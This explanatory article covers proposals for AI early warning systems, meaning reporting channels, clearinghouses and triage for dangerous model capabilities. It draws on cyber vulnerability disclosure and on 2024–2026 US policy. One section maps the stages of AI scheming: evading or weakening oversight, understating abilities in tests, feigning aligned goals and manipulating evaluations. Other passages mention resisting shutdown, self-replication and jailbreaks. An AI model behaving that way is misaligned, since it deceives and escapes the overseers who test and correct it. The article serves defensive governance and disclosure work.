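# AI early warning systems for dangerous capabilities: reporting channels, clearinghouses and triage

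## What an AI early warning system is and why it was proposed

An AI early warning system collects evidence that an AI model can do something dangerous, judges which evidence is serious, and gets it to people who can prepare before the ability spreads. Governments already run similar offices for other hazards. In the United States, banks report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, and companies that spill oil or chemicals call the National Response Center. The idea is newer for AI, and the fullest version is a June 2024 proposal for the US government.

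The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, test them before release. These tests, called evaluations, are structured attempts to find out what a model can do, and the developer, a contractor or a government may run them. Some evaluations look for dual-use capabilities, which serve legitimate purposes but could also do serious harm, such as finding security holes in software. If an evaluation finds one, no settled federal rule specifies who in government should hear of it or what that official should then do. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024) said it was "not clear what should happen when a dual-use capability is discovered". More than two years later, Congress had not passed a federal AI law, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to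 US lawmakers* (2026), though California and some other states have their own laws. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the means to restrain AI, describes the extreme case, in which a company trains and releases a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knows that it exists.

### How a report would travel

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, June 2024) proposes dividing the work among three roles. A finder is whoever first identifies a capability, which may be the developer's own test team, a contracted tester such as METR (an organisation that measures what AI models can do), an independent researcher or a government evaluator. The finder sends a capability report to a clearinghouse, which the paper calls the coordinator. The coordinator's staff collect the reports, sort them by urgency (triage) and pass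 the serious ones to defenders. A defender is any agency, company or other body that can reduce the harm, such as a cybersecurity agency or a firm that makes synthetic DNA to order. One organisation can hold two roles. For example, a developer that discovers a dangerous capability in its own model is usually also the first defender able to act on it.

O'Brien and colleagues follow one imaginary report through this chain. A leading company tests a model partway through training and sees a leap in its ability to find and exploit security holes in critical infrastructure without human help. The company reports this to the clearinghouse, which forwards the report to CISA, the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. In this design, CISA leads a standing group of defenders against cyber threats. It verifies the evaluation, finds the result alarming and takes it to the National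 Security Council, while the developer tightens security around the model and limits its deployment. Federal agencies then work with the developer to use the model to find holes in the infrastructure so that operators can patch them. When an adversary builds a model of similar ability a year later and attacks, the attack achieves very little.

This is a favorable case because a company reports its finding before anyone outside has the model, the threat falls clearly within one agency's field, defenders know how to apply the remedy, and the adversary takes a year. The proposal's other worked example is less favorable. Improvements to an open-source biological design tool substantially help anyone designing a pathogen, and the best that governments can do is track progress and develop countermeasures gradually.

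Something close to the cyber story happened in April 2026, when Anthropic, one of the leading developers, announced that it would give its new model Mythos to selected partners first so that they could harden their defences before wider release, as CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Anthropic chose the partners itself, whereas a public office would have had a large part in that choice under the 2024 proposal.

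An early warning system of this kind handles reports about what AI systems can do, while incident reporting covers cases where an AI system has caused harm or come close to it. Kraprayoon and colleagues think both are worth having, but only a capability report can arrive before the first serious incident. They compare their system to a fire alarm. It would be a small office, inexpensive to run, that reacts to large, sudden jumps in what models can do. Several of the experts whom O'Brien and colleagues consulted were concerned that capabilities might grow in steps too small to set off the alarm, and wanted the government to prepare for continuous monitoring as well.

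In mid-2024, Kraprayoon and colleagues saw no immediate concern that the models of that time could meaningfully help anyone threaten national security, so a warning system seemed sufficient. That judgement quickly became outdated. In October 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, argued in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that cyber defenders have a brief and possibly temporary advantage, and that they should use it to fix weaknesses before offensive capabilities become widely available. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells the tools it wants defenders to use. Still, a developer is now publicly making much the same case for time to prepare that six think-tank researchers made in 2024.

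### The cybersecurity practice behind the design

The three roles come from coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the usual way of handling newly discovered software flaws. If someone who finds a security flaw announces it immediately, attackers learn about it at the same time as users, who can do little until the software's maker has a fix. But if the finder tells no one, the flaw stays unfixed for the next person who finds it.

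The compromise is coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), which the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has arranged since it opened in 1988, according to the *CERT Guide to CVD*. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* sets out the usual sequence. The finder first reports the flaw privately to the vendor, the company that makes or maintains the product. The vendor checks that the flaw is real, ranks it against other work and prepares a remedy, ideally a software patch. Then the parties publish the flaw and the remedy, and the people who run the software install the fix. Many cases need no coordinator, but finders and vendors turn to CERT/CC when one cannot reach the other, when several vendors may share the flaw, or when they disagree about how serious it is. Throughout the case, everyone involved keeps asking what to do with the information and who else needs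 it, and the case closes when there is nothing left to do and nobody else to tell.

Publication of a flaw waits for a fix, but only for a limited time. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires changing a technical standard. CERT/CC reasons that researchers who see no prospect of responsible publication often publish on their own to pressure the vendor to act. The US government's version, CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, gives users time to apply a fix before the public announcement, but CISA may publish after 45 days if the vendor does not respond. CERT/CC also warns that leaks become more likely as an embargo lengthens and more parties join it, and that other people can find the same flaw.

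Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is still spreading. In July 2026, CISA, the National Security Agency and partners abroad issued guidance to help software makers set up disclosure programmes, with outside coordinators to supplement or replace an in-house one, according to WaterISAC's *CISA and International Partners Publish Guidance on Establishing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (2026). The practice fits AI less well. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, credits the security community with three decades of development but finds that existing disclosure systems lack precedents for many cases specific to machine learning. Dangerous capabilities are even further than AI flaws from what the practice was designed to handle.

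### Where the analogy fails

O'Brien and colleagues say they based their process only "loosely" on vulnerability disclosure, and the difference matters most when a problem has to be fixed. A software vendor can release a patch that removes a flaw for everyone who installs it. An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can cut off users, restrict functions or withdraw the model, much as the operator of a cloud service can, according to CERT/CC, fix a fault in place. But anyone who has a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, can run it. If a thief takes the weights or the developer publishes them, nothing the developer later does to its own version changes those copies. Even keeping the weights secure only delays the problem, because O'Brien and colleagues expect other developers to train equivalent models as the necessary techniques and computing power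 get cheaper.

They therefore say that a warning helps only if hostile actors do not yet know the capability is available, or know but cannot get hold of a system that has it. Both protections weaken over time. Until they fail, the warning gives other people time to make the capability less harmful, and most of these people had no part in building the model. For example, DNA synthesis companies can improve the screening of their orders, and electricity utilities can harden their networks. Unlike in ordinary vulnerability disclosure, where the vendor writes the fix, the developer may do everything asked of it and still depend on organisations it has never dealt with to do the main work.

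Public disclosure also suits dangerous capabilities less well than software flaws. Users learn from a notice about a software flaw that they need to install a fix, but a notice about a capability may show attackers what to look for while giving the public nothing to install. O'Brien and colleagues therefore try to limit the knowledge to those who need it, and their design has no obvious counterpart to the 45-day deadline for publishing software flaws. That deadline puts pressure on slow vendors, and it is hard to see what would put the same pressure on a slow agency. The proposal does call for deadlines on reports, but they apply to the developers who find the capabilities, not to the agency.

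Recognising a dangerous capability is also harder than recognising a software vulnerability. CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as a condition or behaviour that lets someone violate a security policy, and an engineer can often confirm one by reproducing the violation. A capability comes in degrees, and it may be what customers are paying for. The analogy with vulnerabilities holds best for cyber capabilities, where much of the remedy is patching other people's software, and probably worst for biological ones.

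### The 2024 proposal and the evidence for it

Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee, Jam Kraprayoon, Bill Anderson-Samways, Oscar Delaney and Zoe Williams wrote the proposal and published it through the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It covers only US companies, US law and the US government. They drew up a preliminary list of gaps and some tentative recommendations from desk research, then discussed these with 66 experts from governments, AI companies, think tanks, testing organisations and universities. Seven of the experts attended a pilot workshop, after which the team switched to individual interviews because busy officials and executives could schedule them more easily. They revised the design as they received criticism, and the final gaps and recommendations differ substantially from the original ones.

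The proposal has received a good deal of informed criticism but has not been tested. A former official can point out that an agency has no authority to share a document, and a company lawyer can explain why the company would rather not send it. Neither can say how many reports would arrive in a year, how many would be wrong, or whether a defender would act in time. The experts' input is also not independent confirmation, because their objections shaped the design, and O'Brien and colleagues say that taking part did not imply endorsement.

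The research identified four gaps. One, which O'Brien and colleagues call the evaluation gap, is a shortage of reliable tests and a lack of agreement on which capabilities are dangerous. Several interviewees doubted that existing evaluations captured the risks that worried them, and some pointed out that a test built for one company's model may not work on another's. The proposal assumes that evaluation techniques exist and will improve, and does not try to close this gap itself. That is a big assumption, because a clearinghouse can pass on only what a test has detected. In August 2026, *The Closing Window* still described the modelling of AI threats as nascent and noted that benchmarks often miss important capabilities, so officials struggle to translate a test score into a level of risk.

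The reporting gap arises when people who discover dangerous AI capabilities have reasons not to tell the government, such as fear of leaks or legal trouble. Independent researchers also had no obvious office to report to.

In 2024, developers were already sending some test results to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls. But nobody had given BIS the task of distributing what it learned, and it was poorly placed to share the information widely among agencies, which is the coordination gap. The defence gap is in responding to threats. CISA handles cyber threats and the health department handles biological ones, but no agency was clearly responsible for the risk of a model that deceives its operators or acts on its own. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the clearinghouse might have to handle such risks until a more suitable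 agency takes them over.

Their main remedy is for Congress to create the clearinghouse and strengthen the duty to report to it, with lead agencies organising the defenders. The longer report listed four possible host agencies without choosing one. Kraprayoon and colleagues placed the office in BIS in their companion memo, which the Federation of American Scientists published on 26 June 2024. At least one later paper, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), uses the same structure. It keeps the finders and the coordinator, extends the scheme to Europe and Britain, and takes its other ideas from bank regulation.

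The legal context for the proposal has changed since 2024. BIS received its reports under an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, which required reporting from developers of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025). Kraprayoon and colleagues warned that the next administration might overturn the requirement, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, according to the law firm Lewis Brisbois in *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*. On 2 June 2026 he signed a different order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It provides for a voluntary framework through which developers can show the government their most cyber-capable models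 up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. It also orders the Treasury to form a clearinghouse, but for software flaws rather than model capabilities. Officials finished the framework in August, but in September CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House had still not published it.

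## Which capabilities should be reported

### What "dual-use" means

The word "dual-use" comes from export control, where it describes goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. *Double-edged tech*, a 2024 brief from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, takes this meaning from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement that 42 countries recognise. Research policy uses the word more broadly, for anything that can do both good and harm. Under US rules, for example, pathogen research counts as dual-use if it might affect public health, crops, animals, the environment or national security. A model that helps a gang steal from bank accounts is dual-use in this broader sense, even if it has no military use.

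The two meanings lead governments to do different things. In June 2026 the Commerce Department treated AI models as controlled exports when it ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The law firm Mayer Brown called this step unprecedented in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), and an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog concluded that the models were unlikely to fit an existing category on the export control list. A capability report only informs people who can prepare for the harm, whereas an export licence restricts who may have a model. An early warning system needs the broader meaning because those people need to hear about criminal uses as much as military ones.

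O'Brien and colleagues take their definition from Executive Order 14110, the Biden order of October 2023. The order's text in the Federal Register (2023) defines a "dual-use foundation model" as one with at least tens of billions of parameters that developers train on broad data and people can apply in many contexts. It must also perform well, or "could be easily modified" to perform well, at tasks that seriously endanger security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The order gives three examples:

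- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or concealment.

A model meets this definition even if its developer has added safeguards to keep users from accessing the dangerous capability. This rule makes sense for a warning system because safeguards can fail, and anyone who steals the model's weights can remove them.

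But the order defines a type of model, and a reporting system needs a definition of the findings that should be reported. The NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, used "foundation model" and "dual-use foundation model" as synonyms in a report on open models, though it noted that not every foundation model displays dual-use capabilities. For a report to be useful to an electricity utility, it has to say which task the model can do, not just that the model is dual-use. O'Brien and colleagues therefore keep only the part of the order's definition about dangerous tasks.

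They also want to add social engineering and autonomy. Social engineering includes deception, persuasion, manipulation and political strategy. Autonomy includes long-term planning, a model's awareness of its own situation, and the ability to copy itself to new machines and adapt without human help. They want officials to update the list over time, acknowledge that some dangerous capabilities also help defenders, and specify how capable a model must be before the risk counts as "serious".

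Most of the additions are practical, because developers or governments already test for them or have said they might. Social engineering is harder to define, because persuasion and political strategy have ordinary uses, such as drafting sales letters and advising campaigns. It's also unclear which defender would receive a report that a model had become 10% more persuasive, or what that defender would do.

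### Capabilities, incidents and other kinds of warning

People who work on AI risk exchange several kinds of information that are easy to confuse. Suppose that a model is good at attacking the software that runs power stations:

| Kind of information | Example | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in control software | Prepare for anyone who may get a similar model |
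| Incident | Someone uses the model to break into a power station, or nearly succeeds | Limit the damage and prevent a repeat |
| Software vulnerability | One control program accepts commands without a password | Patch that program |
| Threat intelligence | A criminal group is trying to get hold of the model | Watch and obstruct the group |
| Propensity | The model attacks systems that its user told it to leave alone | Retrain, restrict or withdraw the model |

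*FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories of information that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, agreed to share in March 2025. "Vulnerabilities" are weaknesses in AI models, such as jailbreaks, which get round a model's safeguards. "Threats" are attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them. "Capabilities of concern" are those that could cause large-scale harm to society. The Forum's *Progress Update* gives CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and model autonomy as examples.

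The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response* treats incident reporting as a separate process, in which industry reports to an authority after the event and within a set period. A developer that wants to tell a government about a new capability can do so informally, and the forum expects the two sides to agree on what is useful to share. This suits developers, but it gives a clearinghouse little assurance that it will hear about the worst findings.

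Propensity is the hardest item in the table to distinguish from capability. The 2023 order's example of evading human control covers a model that can deceive its overseers, whether or not it ever does. A model that can hack is dangerous mainly when someone misuses it, unless it also tends to hack unasked, which makes it dangerous whoever uses it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently worrying propensity may deserve a report too. An incident can also be the first evidence of a capability, and should then lead to both an incident report and a capability report.

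### The argument for reporting before any harm

Incident reporting alone would be simpler, and officials would have real events to examine. The 2024 proposals' argument for collecting capability reports as well depends on five premises:

1. Some harms are too severe to wait for. Kraprayoon and colleagues have in mind threats that could kill hundreds or thousands of people.
2. Tests can reveal a capability before anyone uses it to do harm. Developers already test their models for help with weapons, hacking and self-replication.
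3. The most advanced models usually show a capability first, and cheaper training brings it within reach of many more people later.
4. Defenders can do something useful in the meantime. Besides patching and screening, governments can order tests of similar models to see how widespread the capability is, or warn allies, and cloud companies can refuse to host a model.
5. Incident reports come too late to give the same notice.

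One objection is that evidence about capabilities is speculative. A test shows that a model completed a task under conditions the testers chose, but a real attacker also needs a motive, money, materials and luck. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations found only limited evidence that models at the time significantly worsened dual-use risks. US Representative Ted Lieu told Politico that year that he would need to know the actual threat or harm before he could legislate.

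O'Brien and colleagues quote Lieu in support of their proposal, because someone has to collect the evidence he asked for. They also expect defenders to verify a report before doing anything drastic. If the report is wrong, the government has wasted some staff time, a small loss compared with missing a real threat. This argument is good as long as a report leads to more testing, but it is much weaker if a government responds to a doubtful report by immediately withdrawing a product from the market.

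The premise about testing is also stronger in some fields than in others. If a model breaks into a realistic copy of a company's network, testers have seen the capability they were worried about. Nobody will build a biological weapon to check whether a model's instructions work, so testers rely on partial tasks and expert judgement. This is partly why incident reports remain necessary, because over time they show whether the capabilities that alarmed testers are the ones people misuse.

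### What should trigger a report

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the simplest trigger for reporting. A developer can estimate it before training starts, without running any tests. The 2023 order set a general threshold of 10^26 operations and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Kraprayoon and colleagues keep the 10^26 threshold and want officials to have legal authority to change it. They would consider lowering it to 10^25 if better algorithms produced the same ability from less compute, or if new scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks) brought out dangerous behaviour in models already released. They would consider raising it to 10^27 if society adapted or if models at the old threshold proved harmless.

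The amount of compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and it doesn't show which dangerous tasks the model can perform. Under the memo's proposal, compute mainly determines who must report. A developer above the compute limit would send a full account of its dual-use evaluations and their results, so the clearinghouse would have to separate the alarming results from the unremarkable ones itself.

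A benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks, measures ability more directly. President Trump's June 2026 order, published in the Federal Register, uses a benchmark trigger for cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models pass the threshold and become "covered frontier models". The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the order does not define "advanced cyber capabilities" and apparently leaves the definition to a classified process. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the threshold is also classified and that officials share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know which models or thresholds the framework covered.

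If the order's benchmark and threshold were public, a developer could tune a model to score just below the threshold, and attackers might learn what officials fear most. But while they are secret, researchers outside the process cannot tell whether something they have found is important enough to report. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that became very good at designing pathogens would not trigger it.

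Uplift, the improvement a model makes to a person's ability to do a harmful task, is closer to what defenders want to know. To measure it, testers can give one group the model and a similar group only the tools that people already had, then compare how many in each group succeed at the same task. If a fraction p₁ succeeds with the model and p₀ without it, testers can express uplift as the difference p₁ − p₀ or the ratio p₁/p₀, and the choice can change which results look more serious. A rise from 1% to 3% adds only two percentage points but triples the number of successes, while a rise from 50% to 60% adds ten points but only a fifth more successes. For an attack that could kill thousands, tripling a small chance may be more alarming than the larger rise in percentage points.

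Uplift studies take time because they need human volunteers, and their results depend on which tools the comparison group already has. Those tools now include earlier AI models. As these models improve, each new one can show little uplift over the last even while the overall danger grows.

The last candidate is a developer's own safety threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines capability thresholds as capabilities, specified in advance, at which extra safety measures become necessary. Three frontier companies had published policies with such thresholds by then. Later that year, Pistillo and Stix (2024) found in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* that the policies treated reporting differently. Anthropic promised to notify a US government body if a model needed more than its "ASL-2" level of protection. Google DeepMind was exploring how to alert outside bodies when a model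 reached an evaluation threshold. OpenAI's framework had no provision for notifying the government.

Anthropic and OpenAI also listed the simpler abilities they tested for as steps toward dangerous autonomy, and both lists included acquiring resources, resisting shutdown and self-replication. A developer's threshold is useful because the company knows its model well and has planned a response in advance. However, the company chooses the threshold and can change it. The threshold also marks when the developer needs better safeguards, and a hospital or a utility may need to start preparing well before then.

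These triggers would probably work best together. Compute can determine which developers have to test, benchmarks can check each new version with little effort, and uplift studies can then focus on the few results that look alarming. A developer's own threshold is a useful backstop, because a company that has decided a model needs stronger protection can hardly argue that the finding was too minor to report.

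### Reporting the earlier steps

Pistillo and Stix, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argue that under existing arrangements governments learn of dangerous capabilities too late, often only when a model is released. They propose reporting "precursory capabilities", the simpler skills a model needs before it can do something dangerous. The idea comes from event trees, which nuclear engineers use to map how an accident could unfold. They give the example of a thief who wants to rob a vault and so must be able to pick locks, which requires good hand-eye coordination, which in turn requires being able to see or feel the lock.

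They arrange such skills in zones that lead up to a red line, a level of risk unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Developers would agree on the zones and report each precursory skill when their internal tests first detected it, before they released the model. Existing company thresholds mostly describe levels of ability and vary between companies. The zones would instead be common to all developers and consist of skills that the next stage depends on.

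Their worked example is scheming, in which a model secretly and strategically pursues goals that conflict with those its developers intended. In the mildest zones, the model can reason about itself and about people's ability to affect it. Further along, it can reason that people oversee it, that its goals differ from theirs, and that it could pursue them covertly. It can then reason that being discovered would make it less likely to succeed, so it would need to evade or weaken oversight. Nearer the red line, it can achieve goals covertly, understate its abilities in tests, or pretend to share its developers' goals. After that, it can do the same under strong oversight, and in the red zone it can manipulate evaluations without anyone noticing.

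The approach would give earlier warning, but necessary skills are often very common. Almost any useful general-purpose model can pursue a goal, so reporting every skill in the mildest zones would mean reporting almost every model. It's also hard to know which skills are necessary, because a model might reach a dangerous capability without them, by a route that nobody had mapped. Pistillo and Stix present their scheming chart as an illustration and want researchers to work out the causal links in more detail.

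The early zones of scheming still deserve attention because once a model can hide its abilities during tests, testers can no longer trust the results that would show it approaching the red line. A workable compromise might be to put the mildest skills in periodic summaries and report the later ones immediately.

### Hard cases

A dispute in June 2026 centred on a jailbreak that exposed an already widely known capability. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), an export control directive forced the company to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all its customers. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way round Fable 5's safeguards, which the company said amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. It said a demonstration had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models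 could find without a jailbreak. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so this account comes from Anthropic alone, which had a commercial interest in restoring access. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Under the 2023 definition, a jailbreak doesn't create a dual-use capability, because the model already counted as dual-use with its safeguards on. It may still matter to defenders, since it can give more people access to the capability. If the clearinghouse already has a report on the capability, the jailbreak should be added to it. If the jailbreak reveals an ability that the developer's tests missed, it should get a new report. If Anthropic was right that other public models could do the same, defenders would have learned very little from this jailbreak.

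Other capabilities appear only when someone adds tools. A model might fail a hacking test on its own but pass once a researcher connects it to a debugger and lets it try repeatedly. The 2023 definition includes models that someone could "easily" modify, but doesn't define "easily". O'Brien and colleagues expect that the system may need to accept reports from a wider range of finders over time, partly because outsiders can draw new abilities from older models. A report on such a capability should describe the model and tools together, and the money and skill needed to combine them. A result that took a team of experts six months is much less urgent than one that a student can reproduce in a weekend with free software.

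An open model that is cheap to train and matches last year's best models would not set off most of the triggers. Its developer may have used too little compute to reach the limit, and the model may have too few parameters to fit the 2023 definition. An uplift study that compared it with last year's best model would find no improvement. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the older approach to dual-use goods, wouldn't cover it either, because it excludes software that is generally available to the public.

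Yet once such a model is released, an attacker may no longer need to steal anything or get past a company's safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues would start with the most advanced models, which is reasonable because the most powerful new capabilities should appear there first. But a clearinghouse that tracked only new capabilities could miss the point at which an old one became available to everyone. The company that publishes the model may have no duty to report it, so the clearinghouse would probably have to watch for such releases itself.

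A reporting rule based on sudden jumps can miss a capability that improves in small steps. Suppose a model completes 10% of a set of difficult hacking tasks, and each new version completes another five percentage points. A rule that requires a report after any jump of 15 points would never apply, even though the model would complete 50% of the tasks after eight new versions and 70% after twelve. A fixed threshold of 50% would trigger a report at the eighth new version, but defenders would get no notice while the score was climbing. Somebody who tracked the scores could see the trend after three or four versions and estimate when the model would reach 50%.

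An alarm system requires developers to report a result only when it crosses some limit, whereas continuous monitoring requires them to repeat comparable tests on each version and report the results even when nothing looks wrong. Kraprayoon and colleagues, who proposed the alarm, would move to monitoring once there was firmer evidence that models had major implications for national security. Monitoring would let agencies follow gradual gains, including those that developers make after training, and respond to them faster. In 2024, BIS proposed a rule between the two, which would have required developers to report every quarter.

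For cyber capabilities, the case for moving to monitoring now looks strong, because the US government has set up a classified benchmark for them and restricted two models over them. An alarm would still be useful, because capabilities could jump sharply the day after a quarterly report. For biological capabilities, where tests are less conclusive, officials would probably learn more from a trend across several kinds of test than from any single threshold.

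### How vague definitions distort reporting

Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed complained, unprompted, that current definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Pistillo and Stix also note that the voluntary commitments companies made to the White House in 2023 do not specify which "dangerous capabilities" to report, and that Canada's voluntary code calls for "sufficient information" without explaining what is sufficient.

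O'Brien and colleagues expect vagueness about what to report to cause both too many reports and too few. A company will submit doubtful findings if it could be liable for staying silent, but withhold them if it fears that the report will fall outside the law's protections.

A simple calculation shows how both can happen. Suppose a company thinks officials would consider a finding reportable with probability p. If the finding is reportable and the company doesn't file a report, it pays a penalty F. If the finding isn't reportable and the company files, the report has no legal protection and the company expects to lose L, perhaps through a lawsuit or a leak. Preparing the report costs c. The company saves money by filing when pF is greater than (1 − p)L + c, or equivalently when p is greater than (L + c)/(F + L).

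If a company faces a hypothetical penalty of $10 million, would lose $500,000 from an unprotected report and would spend $50,000 preparing it, it should file anything with more than about a 5% chance of being reportable. If the penalty is $1 million and the loss $9 million, it should file only when it is more than about 90% sure. A clear definition of what is reportable moves that chance close to 0 or 100% for most findings, so the sizes of the penalty and the loss matter much less. If the chance is in the middle for most findings, the clearinghouse gets very many reports or hardly any, depending on whether the company's lawyers fear the penalty or the loss more.

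The June 2026 order creates no duty to report, so companies have little reason to report too much. An unclear threshold is more likely to discourage them from reporting. The order reduces this problem for developers by letting them ask the government whether a model under development is covered, but it gives independent researchers no similar way to find out.

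## Who reports, and why reports are withheld or distorted

Even when finders know what counts as reportable, they may have good reasons to keep quiet. Defenders and the public get most of the benefit of a report, while most of the burden falls on the person or company that files it. The size of that burden depends on who the finder is.

### What each finder can see and what it risks

Developers see the most evidence of dangerous capabilities because they can test a model during training, before they add safeguards, and repeat the tests on every new version. No law stops a US developer from volunteering its findings to the government, though O'Brien and colleagues found little guidance in 2024 on how to do so. Companies fear that information they share will leak. A leak could give trade secrets to competitors, and news that a model can help build weapons could damage the company's reputation.

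A report may also lead the government to restrict the product. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners in June 2026, the same month as the export controls on Anthropic's models. When the Commerce Department lifted Anthropic's controls, it reserved the right to reconsider. Whatever prompted these decisions, a company that discovers a new hacking ability in its model now knows that officials can act on it quickly.

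A report can also expose a company to lawsuits, because if someone later uses the model to cause harm, the victims can point to the report as proof that the company knew of the danger. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite legal scholars' warning that fear of being sued can deter developers from documenting risks in the first place. They also note that developers like to boast of models that withstood outside testing, which gives a company a reason to understate how serious a finding is.

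Contracted testers often see a model before release, but they depend on the developer for access. Many have signed non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), and O'Brien and colleagues found no clear way to settle disagreements between a tester and its client about how serious a result is. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests unreleased models for many of the leading developers. In his experience, developers listen but dispute the severity of findings, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. A tester that reports to the government without its client's consent may also lose the client.

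Employees can see both the test results and the argument inside the company about what to do with them, but they may have a great deal to lose by speaking. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Employees also risk dismissal, and it is hard to prove that a dismissal was retaliation. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated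 to her objection and gave another reason, which she denies.

Independent researchers usually see only the released model, with its safeguards on. They are still useful because there are many of them and they try things the developer's staff did not think of. But trying to get harmful answers out of a model breaches most developers' usage policies, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies' promises not to pursue well-meaning security researchers may not cover it. O'Brien and colleagues see a trade-off in giving outsiders more access, since each additional researcher might find a problem but might also publicise it. They suggest rewarding those who disclose privately.

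Government evaluators have no product to protect, and they can test a model against classified knowledge of weapons that no company has. But they depend on developers for access. The 2026 federal framework is voluntary, so developers may be less willing to submit models to an evaluator that has reached alarming conclusions about an earlier one. O'Brien and colleagues thought that companies might be more comfortable reporting to the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, because its parent agency is not a regulator. That might help with access, but an evaluator that relies on developers' goodwill also has a reason to soften its findings.

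### When the test may be a crime

A model might work out something the government has classified, such as a detail of nuclear weapon design. O'Brien and colleagues warn that the person who prompted it could face criminal penalties under the Atomic Energy Act and the Espionage Act for receiving or mishandling the secret, although applying these laws to a model's output may raise new legal questions. Chemistry has a simpler version of the problem, because the surest way to confirm that a model has designed a working controlled substance is to make it, which may be illegal.

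A careful researcher will therefore stop testing once they suspect a dangerous capability, and the clearinghouse will get a weak report or none. Government laboratories are the obvious place to finish such tests because they have staff who can lawfully handle the material. The researcher would still need a way to report the suspicion without admitting to an offence.

Developers run a different legal risk when they warn each other. One company's finding may matter a great deal to a rival about to train a similar model, but competitors who exchange information about unreleased products can attract antitrust scrutiny. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission assured companies that sharing information about cyber threats would not usually raise antitrust problems. O'Brien and colleagues doubt that this assurance extends to information about model capabilities, which is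 often competitively sensitive in itself.

### How jailbreak reporting works in practice

The best recent evidence about the channels researchers use to report to companies comes from jailbreaks. A researcher who gets past a model's safeguards often also discovers what the model can do. In 2024 O'Brien and colleagues recommended that developers create an explicit route for outsiders to report dangerous capabilities, staff it properly and be open about response times. Two years later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that most developers had not done this even for jailbreaks.

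OpenAI and Anthropic were the only developers with any concrete reporting route. Both run bug bounties that reward outsiders for finding jailbreaks that produce information about CBRN weapons. Researchers must gain admission, sign an NDA and submit the jailbreak to the company, which grades it against criteria they can't see. OpenAI's NDA covers all findings and communications. Anthropic's prevents researchers from disclosing even jailbreaks that have already been fixed, unless the company consents.

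These terms are a poor fit for an early warning system. Some jailbreaks work on several companies' models, and a researcher who has reported such a jailbreak to one company may not be free to warn the others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the agreements also keep researchers from telling governments. If they are right, a researcher who signs one to report a danger to the developer can no longer report it to a clearinghouse.

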